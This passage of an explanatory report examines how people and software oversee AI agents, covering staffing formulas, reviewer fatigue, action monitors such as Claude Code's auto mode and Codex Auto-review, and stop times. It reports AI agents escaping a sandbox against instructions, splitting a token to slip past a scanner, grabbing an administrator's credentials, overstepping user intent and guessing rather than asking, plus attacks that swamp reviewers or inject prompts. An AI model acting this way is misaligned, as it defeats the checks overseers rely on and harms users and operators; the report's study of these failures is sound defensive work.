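| Motive to look for errors | Accountability for accuracy, and no reward for speed or approval | Good evidence from other kinds of inspection |

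The main reason to repeat courses is that people forget what they learned. In earlier research that Ho and colleagues review, scores on security quizzes rose after training but fell back within four or five months, and in one study within one month. But repeating a course that barely changes behaviour may add little. The hospital offered training after every failed test for eight months and found a difference of 1.7 points. Among employees who received static pages, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing a later test. This could be because people who keep failing get more chances to complete the training, although Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier failures.

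None of the three phishing trials randomly assigned people to different training frequencies, so they can't show whether monthly training works better than yearly training. Lain and Jost found that training works mainly as a reminder, which is a reason to keep it frequent and short. An occasional one-line message might do as much as a course and take much less time.

The case for continual unaided practice is stronger, because using the machine keeps taking away the work that maintained the overseer's skill. How often overseers need this practice is unknown and probably varies with the task. Banners, traffic lights and decide-first prompts appear at each decision, so they don't rely on overseers remembering earlier training. But the system has to identify which decisions need a warning or prompt.

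## How many agents and alerts can one person oversee?

One person can't read everything that fifty refund agents do, so the retailer has to decide how many agents each overseer looks after and which actions the overseer sees. Robotics researchers worked on the first problem more than twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to direct several robots at once.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level, including the time spent working out what is wrong. The usual formula is

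fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Suppose a refund agent can work for 45 minutes before it reaches a case it can't settle, and an overseer takes five minutes to settle that case. During those 45 minutes the overseer can help nine other agents, so the fan-out is 45/5 + 1 = 10, and the retailer needs five overseers for its fifty agents. For one person to manage all fifty, each agent would have to work for 245 minutes, or about 82 actions, between requests.

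In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula by having students race to search mazes with simulated robots. In mazes with many obstacles, the students kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, and 5.1 of the robots that could plan a short route on their own. In emptier mazes, they kept 9.1 of the planning robots moving. The effort per interaction was about the same for all three types of robot, as the formula predicts when the controls are identical.

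The formula fitted less well in other conditions. Interaction time seemed to rise with the number of robots, probably because the operator had to work out which one needed help and remember what it had been doing. Olsen and Wood also tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck, but the figures were too high because people often stepped in early. A software company's estimate of how long its agent can run unattended may be too high for the same reason.

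Faster agents can also reduce the number one person can oversee. When the researchers made one type of robot five times faster, fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because the robots ran into obstacles sooner. Suppose an upgrade lets each refund agent take 200 actions an hour instead of 20, and each agent still meets a difficult case every 15 actions. Neglect time falls from 45 minutes to 4.5, and one overseer can manage about two agents instead of ten, even though the agents are as reliable as before.

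### When several agents need help at once

A fan-out of ten assumes that each agent needs help just as the overseer finishes with the previous one, but real requests overlap. Suppose the time an agent works before needing help and the time the overseer spends helping it both vary at random around their averages, as standard queueing models assume. Each of the ten agents will then wait an average of about ten minutes for the overseer, who will still be idle for about a sixth of the shift. If the agents stop while they wait, the retailer loses only time, but an agent that keeps working will take about three more actions before the overseer looks at its case.

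Waits are much longer if the agents fail for the same reason. If a bad update confuses all ten at once, the last one waits 45 minutes for help. If one person oversees all fifty, the last one waits more than four hours. The average neglect time from an ordinary month doesn't reflect this risk. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list failures they expect as agents interact, including oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene.

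Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

For the refund agents, a ten-minute wait would cut the estimate from ten agents to four. Four is too low, since an overseer with only four agents would have shorter queues, so the practical number is probably between four and ten.

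Cummings and Mitchell measured two kinds of waiting in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones. Waiting in the queue for the operator's attention averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds. Counting both kinds lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

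The drop was still 36% under a form of live supervision in which the software armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself but gave the operator 30 seconds to veto each step. Participants coped worst with software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but most of the waiting time in both the easier and the harder sessions came from problems operators hadn't noticed.

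Unnoticed problems are likely to be more common with AI agents than with simple robots. An operator can see when a robot has hit a tree and stopped, but a refund agent that misreads an order pays the money and starts on the next case.

### Can more alerts make oversight worse?

The retailer could use an action monitor to find problems that the agents don't report. The monitor would score every action for risk and escalate the riskiest to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how escalating more actions can backfire if reviewers get tired.

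In the model, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)],

where n is the number of actions the reviewer has already handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything at first. After 25 actions, each further one lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

Turan, an independent researcher, applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Most were deliberately difficult to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model together gave each action a risk score. The simulation counted how many of the 83 dangerous actions would get through at each escalation rate because either the monitor or the tired reviewer allowed them.

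| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation run on scored data, without human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation estimates how much harm tiredness would do if it followed this particular curve, which nobody has fitted to real people.

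The formula generously assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but it also has no term for rest, which is harsh because a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. The order of the actions also seems to affect the result. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw all 125 actions would miss about 51% of the dangerous ones. Turan's figure is 57%, so the dangerous actions probably came late in the list, which makes escalating everything look worse.

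The labels are also debatable. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the reviewers agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe.

There is some evidence that reviewers wear out. Srikumar and Nguyen write that computer security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout. That figure doesn't show whether they catch fewer real threats as a result. The closest evidence for agents is the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test, which may have causes other than fatigue.

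If the model is roughly right, an attacker could get a malicious action past the reviewer by putting many harmless ones before it. Turan simulated this with a reviewer capacity of 25. When the monitor escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer still caught the malicious action after nearly 100 harmless ones, but by 250 both policies did equally badly. The simulation seems to assume that the monitor always escalates the malicious action. A monitor that escalates less is also more likely to let that action through without review, so the real advantage of escalating less would be smaller.

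### Two filters for the refund agents

The same trade-off is easier to see with the refund agents, which take 1,000 actions an hour, one of them seriously wrong. Suppose the retailer can choose between two filters. The wide filter flags 80% of bad actions and 5% of good ones, and the narrow filter flags 60% and 1%. These rates and the catch rates below are invented.

| | Wide filter | Narrow filter |
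|---|---|---|
| Bad actions flagged per hour | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Good actions flagged per hour | 49.95 | 9.99 |
| Total cases per hour | about 51 | about 11 |
| Time per case for one overseer | 71 seconds | 5 minutes 40 seconds |
| Bad actions stopped if the wide filter's reviewer is tired (40%) and the narrow filter's is fresh (90%) | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Bad actions stopped if neither reviewer tires (90%) | 0.72 | 0.54 |

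The wide filter flags more bad actions than the narrow one, but a tired reviewer using it stops fewer. If the reviewer doesn't tire, the wide filter leads to more bad actions being stopped. The two filters stop equally many bad actions when the wide filter's reviewer catches 67.5% of those they see, so the retailer needs to measure that catch rate before choosing, for example by planting errors.

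Even a well-rested overseer might miss a larger share of bad cases with the wide filter. The narrow filter leaves enough time for five-minute investigations, but the wide one doesn't. The prevalence effect also favours the narrow filter, because 5.7% of its cases are bad, compared with 1.6% for the wide one.

The retailer could also hire more people. Five overseers sharing the wide filter's cases would have about ten an hour each, roughly one person's load with the narrow filter. If they caught 90%, they would stop 0.72 bad actions an hour instead of 0.54. At $30 an hour each, the four extra overseers would cost $120 an hour, or about $667 for each additional bad action stopped, so hiring them is worthwhile only if a bad action costs the retailer more than that on average.

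Bad actions still get through with either filter. With one fresh reviewer and the narrow filter, 0.46 get through per hour, or about 11 a day if the agents run 24 hours a day.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Alerts can overwhelm someone in a moment, even without a long shift. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created an order worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the firm a total of about £62 million.

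According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the order's size in a field that normally showed its value. Because a data feed was down, the field showed minus 58 million, and the trader took this as confirmation of the size. The system then opened a window of 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the 711 as hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling.

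The hard blocks removed $248 billion of the order. A second window showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK". A trading algorithm began to sell the shares in small pieces. Further controls suspended many of the individual orders, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed an unexpected figure on a risk display and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it. The firm lost $48 million.

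Two other teams could have caught the error. One was covering for colleagues on leave and usually monitored a different kind of trade. Within six seconds, it received 284 alerts about very large orders, and it didn't escalate them. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team missed most of the problem. About 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, this team sent an email, and it followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

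The trader and the first team had more alerts than they could use, while the second team had too few, so Citigroup couldn't have fixed its monitoring just by raising or lowering the number of alerts. A summary might have helped, since one line giving the total value is easier to understand than 711 lines about separate shares, although the second window did give the total and the trader still approved it.

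The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The refund retailer's equivalent would be software that blocks any refund larger than the original payment.

The order in which staff handle alerts matters too. In an earlier incident in May 2018, Citigroup's monitoring tool didn't rank alerts by size or urgency, so staff dealt with them one after another. They didn't see that an exchange had rejected the selling half of a paired trade until after the day's closing auction. The Prudential Regulation Authority put the loss at $2.7 million.

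### Seventy assistants for 3,000 robotaxis

The robotaxi company Waymo appears to have solved the staffing problem. As of 17 February 2026, it had a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, though presumably fewer are on the road at once. The cars give more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour an assistant is on duty.

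But the assistants don't supervise those rides. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that assistants give advice only when a car requests it, that the car can reject the advice, and that staff don't passively watch live video, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a car, and only once it has stopped.

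Remote assistance depends on the machine to detect that it needs help. Under live supervision, a person also has to notice errors the machine hasn't flagged. A remote assistant waiting for a request from the Uber car in Tempe would have had no reason to look until it was too late.

The fan-out formula suits remote assistance because each request marks the end of a car's neglect time. For one assistant to serve 43 cars, each car has to run unaided for at least 42 times as long as a request takes to answer. If a request took one minute to answer, each car could make one about every 43 minutes, ignoring queues. The formula leaves out mistakes that a car makes without asking for help, so Waymo's ratio can't be used to estimate how many cars or AI agents a person could supervise live.

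A staffing ratio also doesn't establish that the service is safe. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Senator Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). His office maintains in its *Remote assistance investigation report* (2026) that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup.

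The required ratio of human overseers to machines can reflect politics as well as how many machines one person can oversee. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

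The refund retailer could staff its agents the way Waymo staffs its cars only if the agents reliably asked for help when they were about to make a mistake. The Magentic-UI agent guessed a missing price instead of asking. If the refund agents also guessed, they would make very few requests, and one overseer would seem to manage all fifty easily.

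## What can software check while an agent is acting?

Software can examine every action an agent proposes, including those that no overseer has time to read. Suppose a refund agent proposes to pay a customer $900 for a returned laptop, but the courier has no record of collecting it. Before any money is sent, software checks the proposal against the agent's permissions, the retailer's fixed rules and the limits of the agent's workspace. An action monitor also checks it, and can block it or escalate it to a person. These layers catch different errors, but a wrong refund can still pass all of them.

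### Permissions, rules and isolation

An agent's permissions determine which tools, files and accounts it can use. If the refund agent has no tool for changing a supplier's bank details, it can't change them by mistake or because a fraudster asked it to. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records a similar limit on Claude Code, which could write only to the folder where the user started it and to that folder's subfolders.

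Permissions don't help with the laptop refund, because the agent needs permission to pay refunds to do its job. They can also fail if an agent finds credentials that nobody meant it to use. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, describes one that tried to run a purge on a calendar service with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A gate outside the agent refused the request seven times.

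This kind of gate enforces a rule, whereas a written instruction such as "never delete customer records" works only if the agent follows it. In the same test, agents with no gate and a neutral instructions file crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These counts are too small to show how much a gate helps on average, and the study included no formal verdict. But the agent that kept trying would probably have succeeded if the rule had only been written down.

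Fixed rules work best for limits that someone can state exactly. Besides blocking any refund larger than the original payment, the retailer could cap each agent at $2,000 of refunds an hour. With fifty agents, the cap limits losses to $100,000 an hour, but it doesn't identify which refunds are wrong. The laptop refund passes both rules, because the customer did pay $900. Rules about commands can also fail because an agent can often write the same command in several ways. Anthropic warns that Claude can sometimes run commands in forms that a user's rules don't match.

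The third layer is an isolated workspace, or sandbox, which limits what an agent's actions can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. All but 720 stayed within the sandbox. Isolation keeps mistakes from spreading, but it doesn't separate good actions from bad ones within the workspace. It also can't contain an action like a refund, which has to send money outside the workspace.

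A sandbox can also have vulnerabilities that let an agent out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that was trying to improve a public benchmark for training small language models. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a chat tool, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

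### Claude Code's auto mode

An action monitor can judge actions that are permitted in general but wrong in the circumstances. The best-documented example is the monitor that Anthropic compared with paid testers, which runs in Claude Code's auto mode. By November 2026, new versions started in this mode by default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic, a proposed action goes through the following steps:

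1. The user's own rules allow the action, deny it or require a prompt. Claude Code sets aside any "allow" rule so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Actions that only read data go ahead, as do edits to files in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. Most other actions, such as running a command or contacting a website, go to the monitor, which is a separate Claude model.
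4. The monitor gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, under instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If that verdict is to block, the model goes over the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

The monitor reads the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls and its proposed action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the monitor into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker might have planted instructions in a web page or file (prompt injection). A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

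When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the monitor became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users plainly asked for.

Much of the monitor's job is deciding what the user has authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. A user can approve a blocked action, but only by naming both the action and what makes it dangerous.

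When the monitor blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the monitor fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that repeated blocks would end a run if there was no user to ask. According to its current documentation, Claude now keeps working, though each blocked action still doesn't run. This makes long unattended jobs more convenient but removes a safeguard from sessions that nobody is watching.

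### How often the monitor is wrong

Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions before releasing it.

| Test set | Measure | First verdict only | Both verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second verdict eliminates about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

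With only 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

A refund monitor with the same error rates would stop 83% of the retailer's serious errors, which occur once an hour, and block about four sound actions an hour. About four serious errors would get through each day, compared with 11 under the narrow filter and fresh reviewer described earlier. Nobody has shown that a monitor can do this well on refunds.

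The monitor would help less against a persistent agent. If each new attempt at a bad action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the monitor, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the monitor will probably keep blocking the same command. But an agent that varies its approach gets a new chance each time, so it matters whether repeated blocks end the run.

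*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, found much worse results. They gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine server work, varying how specific and how risky each one was. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that it should have allowed (20%). Among actions that reached the monitor, the miss rate was 70%. By these figures, 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the monitor because an earlier step had let them through.

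The 81% suggests that the monitor works poorly when the user's intention is unclear, which fits Anthropic's explanation of the misses. It isn't an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, because the requests in this test were vaguer than most real ones and another Claude model judged which actions were wrong, with some human checking.

Anthropic has since strengthened the monitor. According to its August 2026 account, the safety company Apollo Research simulated attacks for two weeks, after which the monitor's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

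### OpenAI's version for Codex

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, called Auto-review, relies more heavily on isolation. Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and a second Codex agent reviews requests to do something outside it. In a sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

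| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor reviews | Most commands and actions outside the project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | User's messages and agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and tool results |
| False alarms | 0.4% of real tool calls | About 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |
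| Limit on repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten of the last 50 reviews |

The error rates don't show which monitor is better. Anthropic measured misses on real actions, while Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones, which may have been easier to recognise. The false-alarm rates also have different denominators, since Codex's reviewer doesn't check the routine actions inside the sandbox.

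The companies made opposite choices about whether the reviewer can read tool results. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer can read them and look up missing facts. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to instructions planted in what it reads. OpenAI reports that testers have sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded in none of 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model using Auto-review. But even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. With full access, the OpenAI model was vulnerable to 19.03% of attacks. Auto-review may have prevented many of those, but switching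 to it also put the model back in a sandbox.

### Judging an action by its effects

A monitor can misjudge a command whose text doesn't reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. Each project defines what "clean" means, so the command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the program's source code in another. Auto mode can read a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, since writing it was a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the monitor may have little more than its name to judge by.

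Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that tries out each command before approving it:

1. The system saves a copy of the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command with the network disconnected and keeps the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted.
4. A monitor compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. If not, the system restores the copy and tells the agent why.

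They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked the agent to run would secretly delete or overwrite a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's monitor without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
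| Caper's monitor with the report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The report let Caper's monitor distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. Without it, the monitor could prevent much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands.

The researchers designed these tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap was smaller, with harm in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode, 6.7% under Caper and 19.7% with no monitor. The researchers ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and monitor, so the results are better evidence about the design than about the product Anthropic sells.

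Caper can't try out an action whose effects extend beyond the workspace, such as a real payment. The retailer could apply the same principle by giving the monitor evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Its software could fetch the courier's record and show it to the monitor beside the proposed refund. Similarly, before a command that might discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work itself and gives the monitor the result.

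With access to the courier's record, a monitor would have good reason to escalate the laptop refund. A person could then phone the courier and find out whether the driver forgot to scan the parcel or nobody collected it. Escalation is the layer best suited to conflicting evidence, but it can't help with errors that every earlier layer missed, and it works only while the person is able to investigate.

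### Harm spread over many steps

Checking each action separately can miss harm that comes from several actions combined. In another incident, OpenAI's long-running model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked one attempt because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. The model stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

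The retailer's rule against refunds larger than the original payment could fail in the same way. If the software compared each refund only with the price, an agent that couldn't refund $4,000 on a $40 kettle could still refund $40 a hundred times. A running total for each order would stop the second refund. Totals for each customer, agent and hour would catch other kinds of accumulation, but only if someone had thought to track them.

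Some harmful sequences of actions can't be detected by keeping a running total. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a simulation in which a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant. The readings show headaches and muscle twitching. The agent then changes the strength, duration and frequency of the stimulation on its own and tells the patient afterwards. An action monitor might accept each adjustment as part of the task, but together they amount to treating a patient without permission. The paper's method uses a language model's internal state to score everything that has happened so far, and it can produce a new score after each step while the agent is still working.

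OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the incidents and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and that the ones they missed were all low severity.

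This is encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no harm only because it timed out.

OpenAI has continued to invest in this approach. In August 2026, during a pause in some of its training, chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved a lot of computing power to "these new monitoring systems", according to the newsletter thezvi. The statement shows that OpenAI considers monitoring important, but not how well the systems work.

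Auto mode falls between the two approaches because its monitor judges one action at a time but can also read earlier tool calls. If a user says "don't deploy until I've checked it", the monitor looks for that message in the conversation each time it judges an action. But Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

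A sequence can also cross organisations. If the refund agent negotiates with a courier's agent, each company's monitor may cover only that company's half of the exchange. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

### What monitoring costs

A monitor that reasons at length about every action would need a lot of computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that a set of Anthropic's classifiers, which screens a chatbot's answers for policy violations, originally added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more demanding one only on whatever looked risky. Auto mode's two verdicts work the same way.

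The delay is modest at the refund agents' pace. Caper's monitor took a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a decision, and 6.4 seconds or more in the slowest 5% of cases. At 20 actions an hour, a refund agent would spend about a minute of each hour waiting. A coding agent that runs a command every few seconds would lose a much larger share of its time, which is one reason to let safe actions skip the monitor.

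Logging everything costs money too, and the records may be split among several companies that don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest recording only a sample of ordinary traffic and monitoring high-risk systems more heavily, as computer security teams do. Sampling can reveal trends, but it is a poor way to stop rare errors. If the retailer examined one action in 1,000, it would have a 0.1% chance of seeing any particular wrong refund. It would do better to check every payment and keep less detail about the agent's searches.

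Logs can also expose private information, such as customers' addresses, purchases and complaints in a refund agent's records. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that organisations should decide in advance what to record, who can read it and how long to keep it. A monitor may not need every detail. Caper's reports, for example, show the monitor that a command printed a password or other credential but omit the credential itself.

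False alarms interrupt useful work, and people may respond by switching the monitor off. In a post about automated code review, OpenAI explains that people bypass defences that are slow or noisy, so it accepted somewhat more misses to get fewer false alarms. A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, because Claude can look for another way to do the task. If the retailer sent each of its four false alarms an hour to an overseer for five minutes, they would take up a third of that person's time and cost $10 an hour.

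To judge whether a monitor is useful, one needs to know how many of its blocks were correct, not just how many it made. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include at least one block, and calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, sessions of 26 actions would produce the same figure even if every action were safe.

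### Should monitors replace routine approval?

The argument for replacing routine approval with software checks is that software doesn't get tired and people approve nearly everything anyway. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, only the monitor's catch rate held steady as sessions went on. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those 116. Asking them to approve every command as well would have caught about 5% of what the monitor missed, while constantly interrupting them.

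Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

An AI monitor may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both. By default, Claude models monitor Claude, and a Codex agent reviews Codex. Vaughan (2026), a software practitioner, discusses data in which AI code reviewers made fewer comments on code from their own company's product. The reviewers could have overlooked the same faults, or the code could already have met their standards. The data also come from reviewing code, which is a different task from approving an action.

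Using another company's model as the monitor may not solve the problem. In Wu and colleagues' test of auto mode, an OpenAI model monitored an agent built on another developer's model and still missed most of the hidden harm, because the harm wasn't in anything the monitor could read. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show that training can help when the text does contain the evidence. They trained a monitor on pairs of cases with the same background but a safe action in one and an unsafe action in the other. On two sets of simulated attacks, it reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, while the agents' usefulness fell by 2.8 percentage points.

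The evidence favours using monitors for routine approvals, where people catch very little, but not removing people from rare, high-stakes decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review important changes to live systems, and most of the monitor's early misses concerned what the user had meant, which the user can quickly clarify. For the refund retailer, the choice of monitor probably matters less than what the monitor can check. Even a model from another company would approve the $900 refund if it could read only the agent's statement that the customer had returned the laptop.

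## How fast can an agent be stopped, and what does delay cost?

Some wrong refunds will get past every check, so the retailer also needs a way to stop an agent that has already started making them. Stop time is the time from an agent's first wrong action to the moment when no further one can occur. It has three parts:

- noticing, which ends when a person or a program recognises that something is wrong,
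- deciding, which ends when someone with the authority to stop the agent chooses to do so, and
- taking effect, which ends when the agent can no longer act.

Measuring the time it takes to notice a problem separately from the time it takes to act on it helps because the two delays need different remedies. A better action monitor shortens the first, but it won't shorten the second at a company where nobody knows who is allowed to switch the agents off.

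### What each minute costs

When an agent repeats similar mistakes and each does limited damage, the loss is roughly

loss = r × c × T,

where r is the number of wrong actions per hour, c is the cost of each and T is the stop time in hours.

Suppose one refund agent develops a fault and starts paying out 20 wrong $80 refunds an hour. The retailer loses about $267 if it stops the agent within ten minutes, and $12,800 if nobody notices until the end of an eight-hour shift. If a bad update gives all fifty agents the same fault, the losses rise to about $13,300 and $640,000. The $2,000 hourly cap on each agent's refunds wouldn't help, because each faulty agent pays out only $1,600 an hour.

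However, an overseer will usually notice a shared fault sooner. Suppose an overseer reads one action in ten as it happens and recognises 80% of the wrong ones. On average, the agents will make 12.5 wrong refunds, costing $1,000, by the time the overseer spots one. A single faulty agent takes about 38 minutes to make that many, while fifty take 45 seconds. But each further minute the retailer spends deciding what to do costs $27 with one faulty agent and $1,333 with fifty. The retailer can therefore take time to investigate a single odd refund, but needs to decide in advance what to do if many agents go wrong at once.

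The formula doesn't work for a single irreversible action. If an agent permanently deletes the customer database, the loss is complete after one step, and stopping the agent only prevents it from doing something else. The stop would have to come before the action takes effect, so it helps to build in a delay. If the retailer holds every refund for H hours before sending the money, the loss becomes

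loss = r × c × max(0, T − H).

If the retailer holds each refund for half an hour, it loses nothing when stopping a faulty agent takes ten minutes, provided it also cancels the refunds still waiting. If stopping the agent takes eight hours, each faulty agent still costs $12,000. The hold also makes honest customers wait half an hour longer for their money.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

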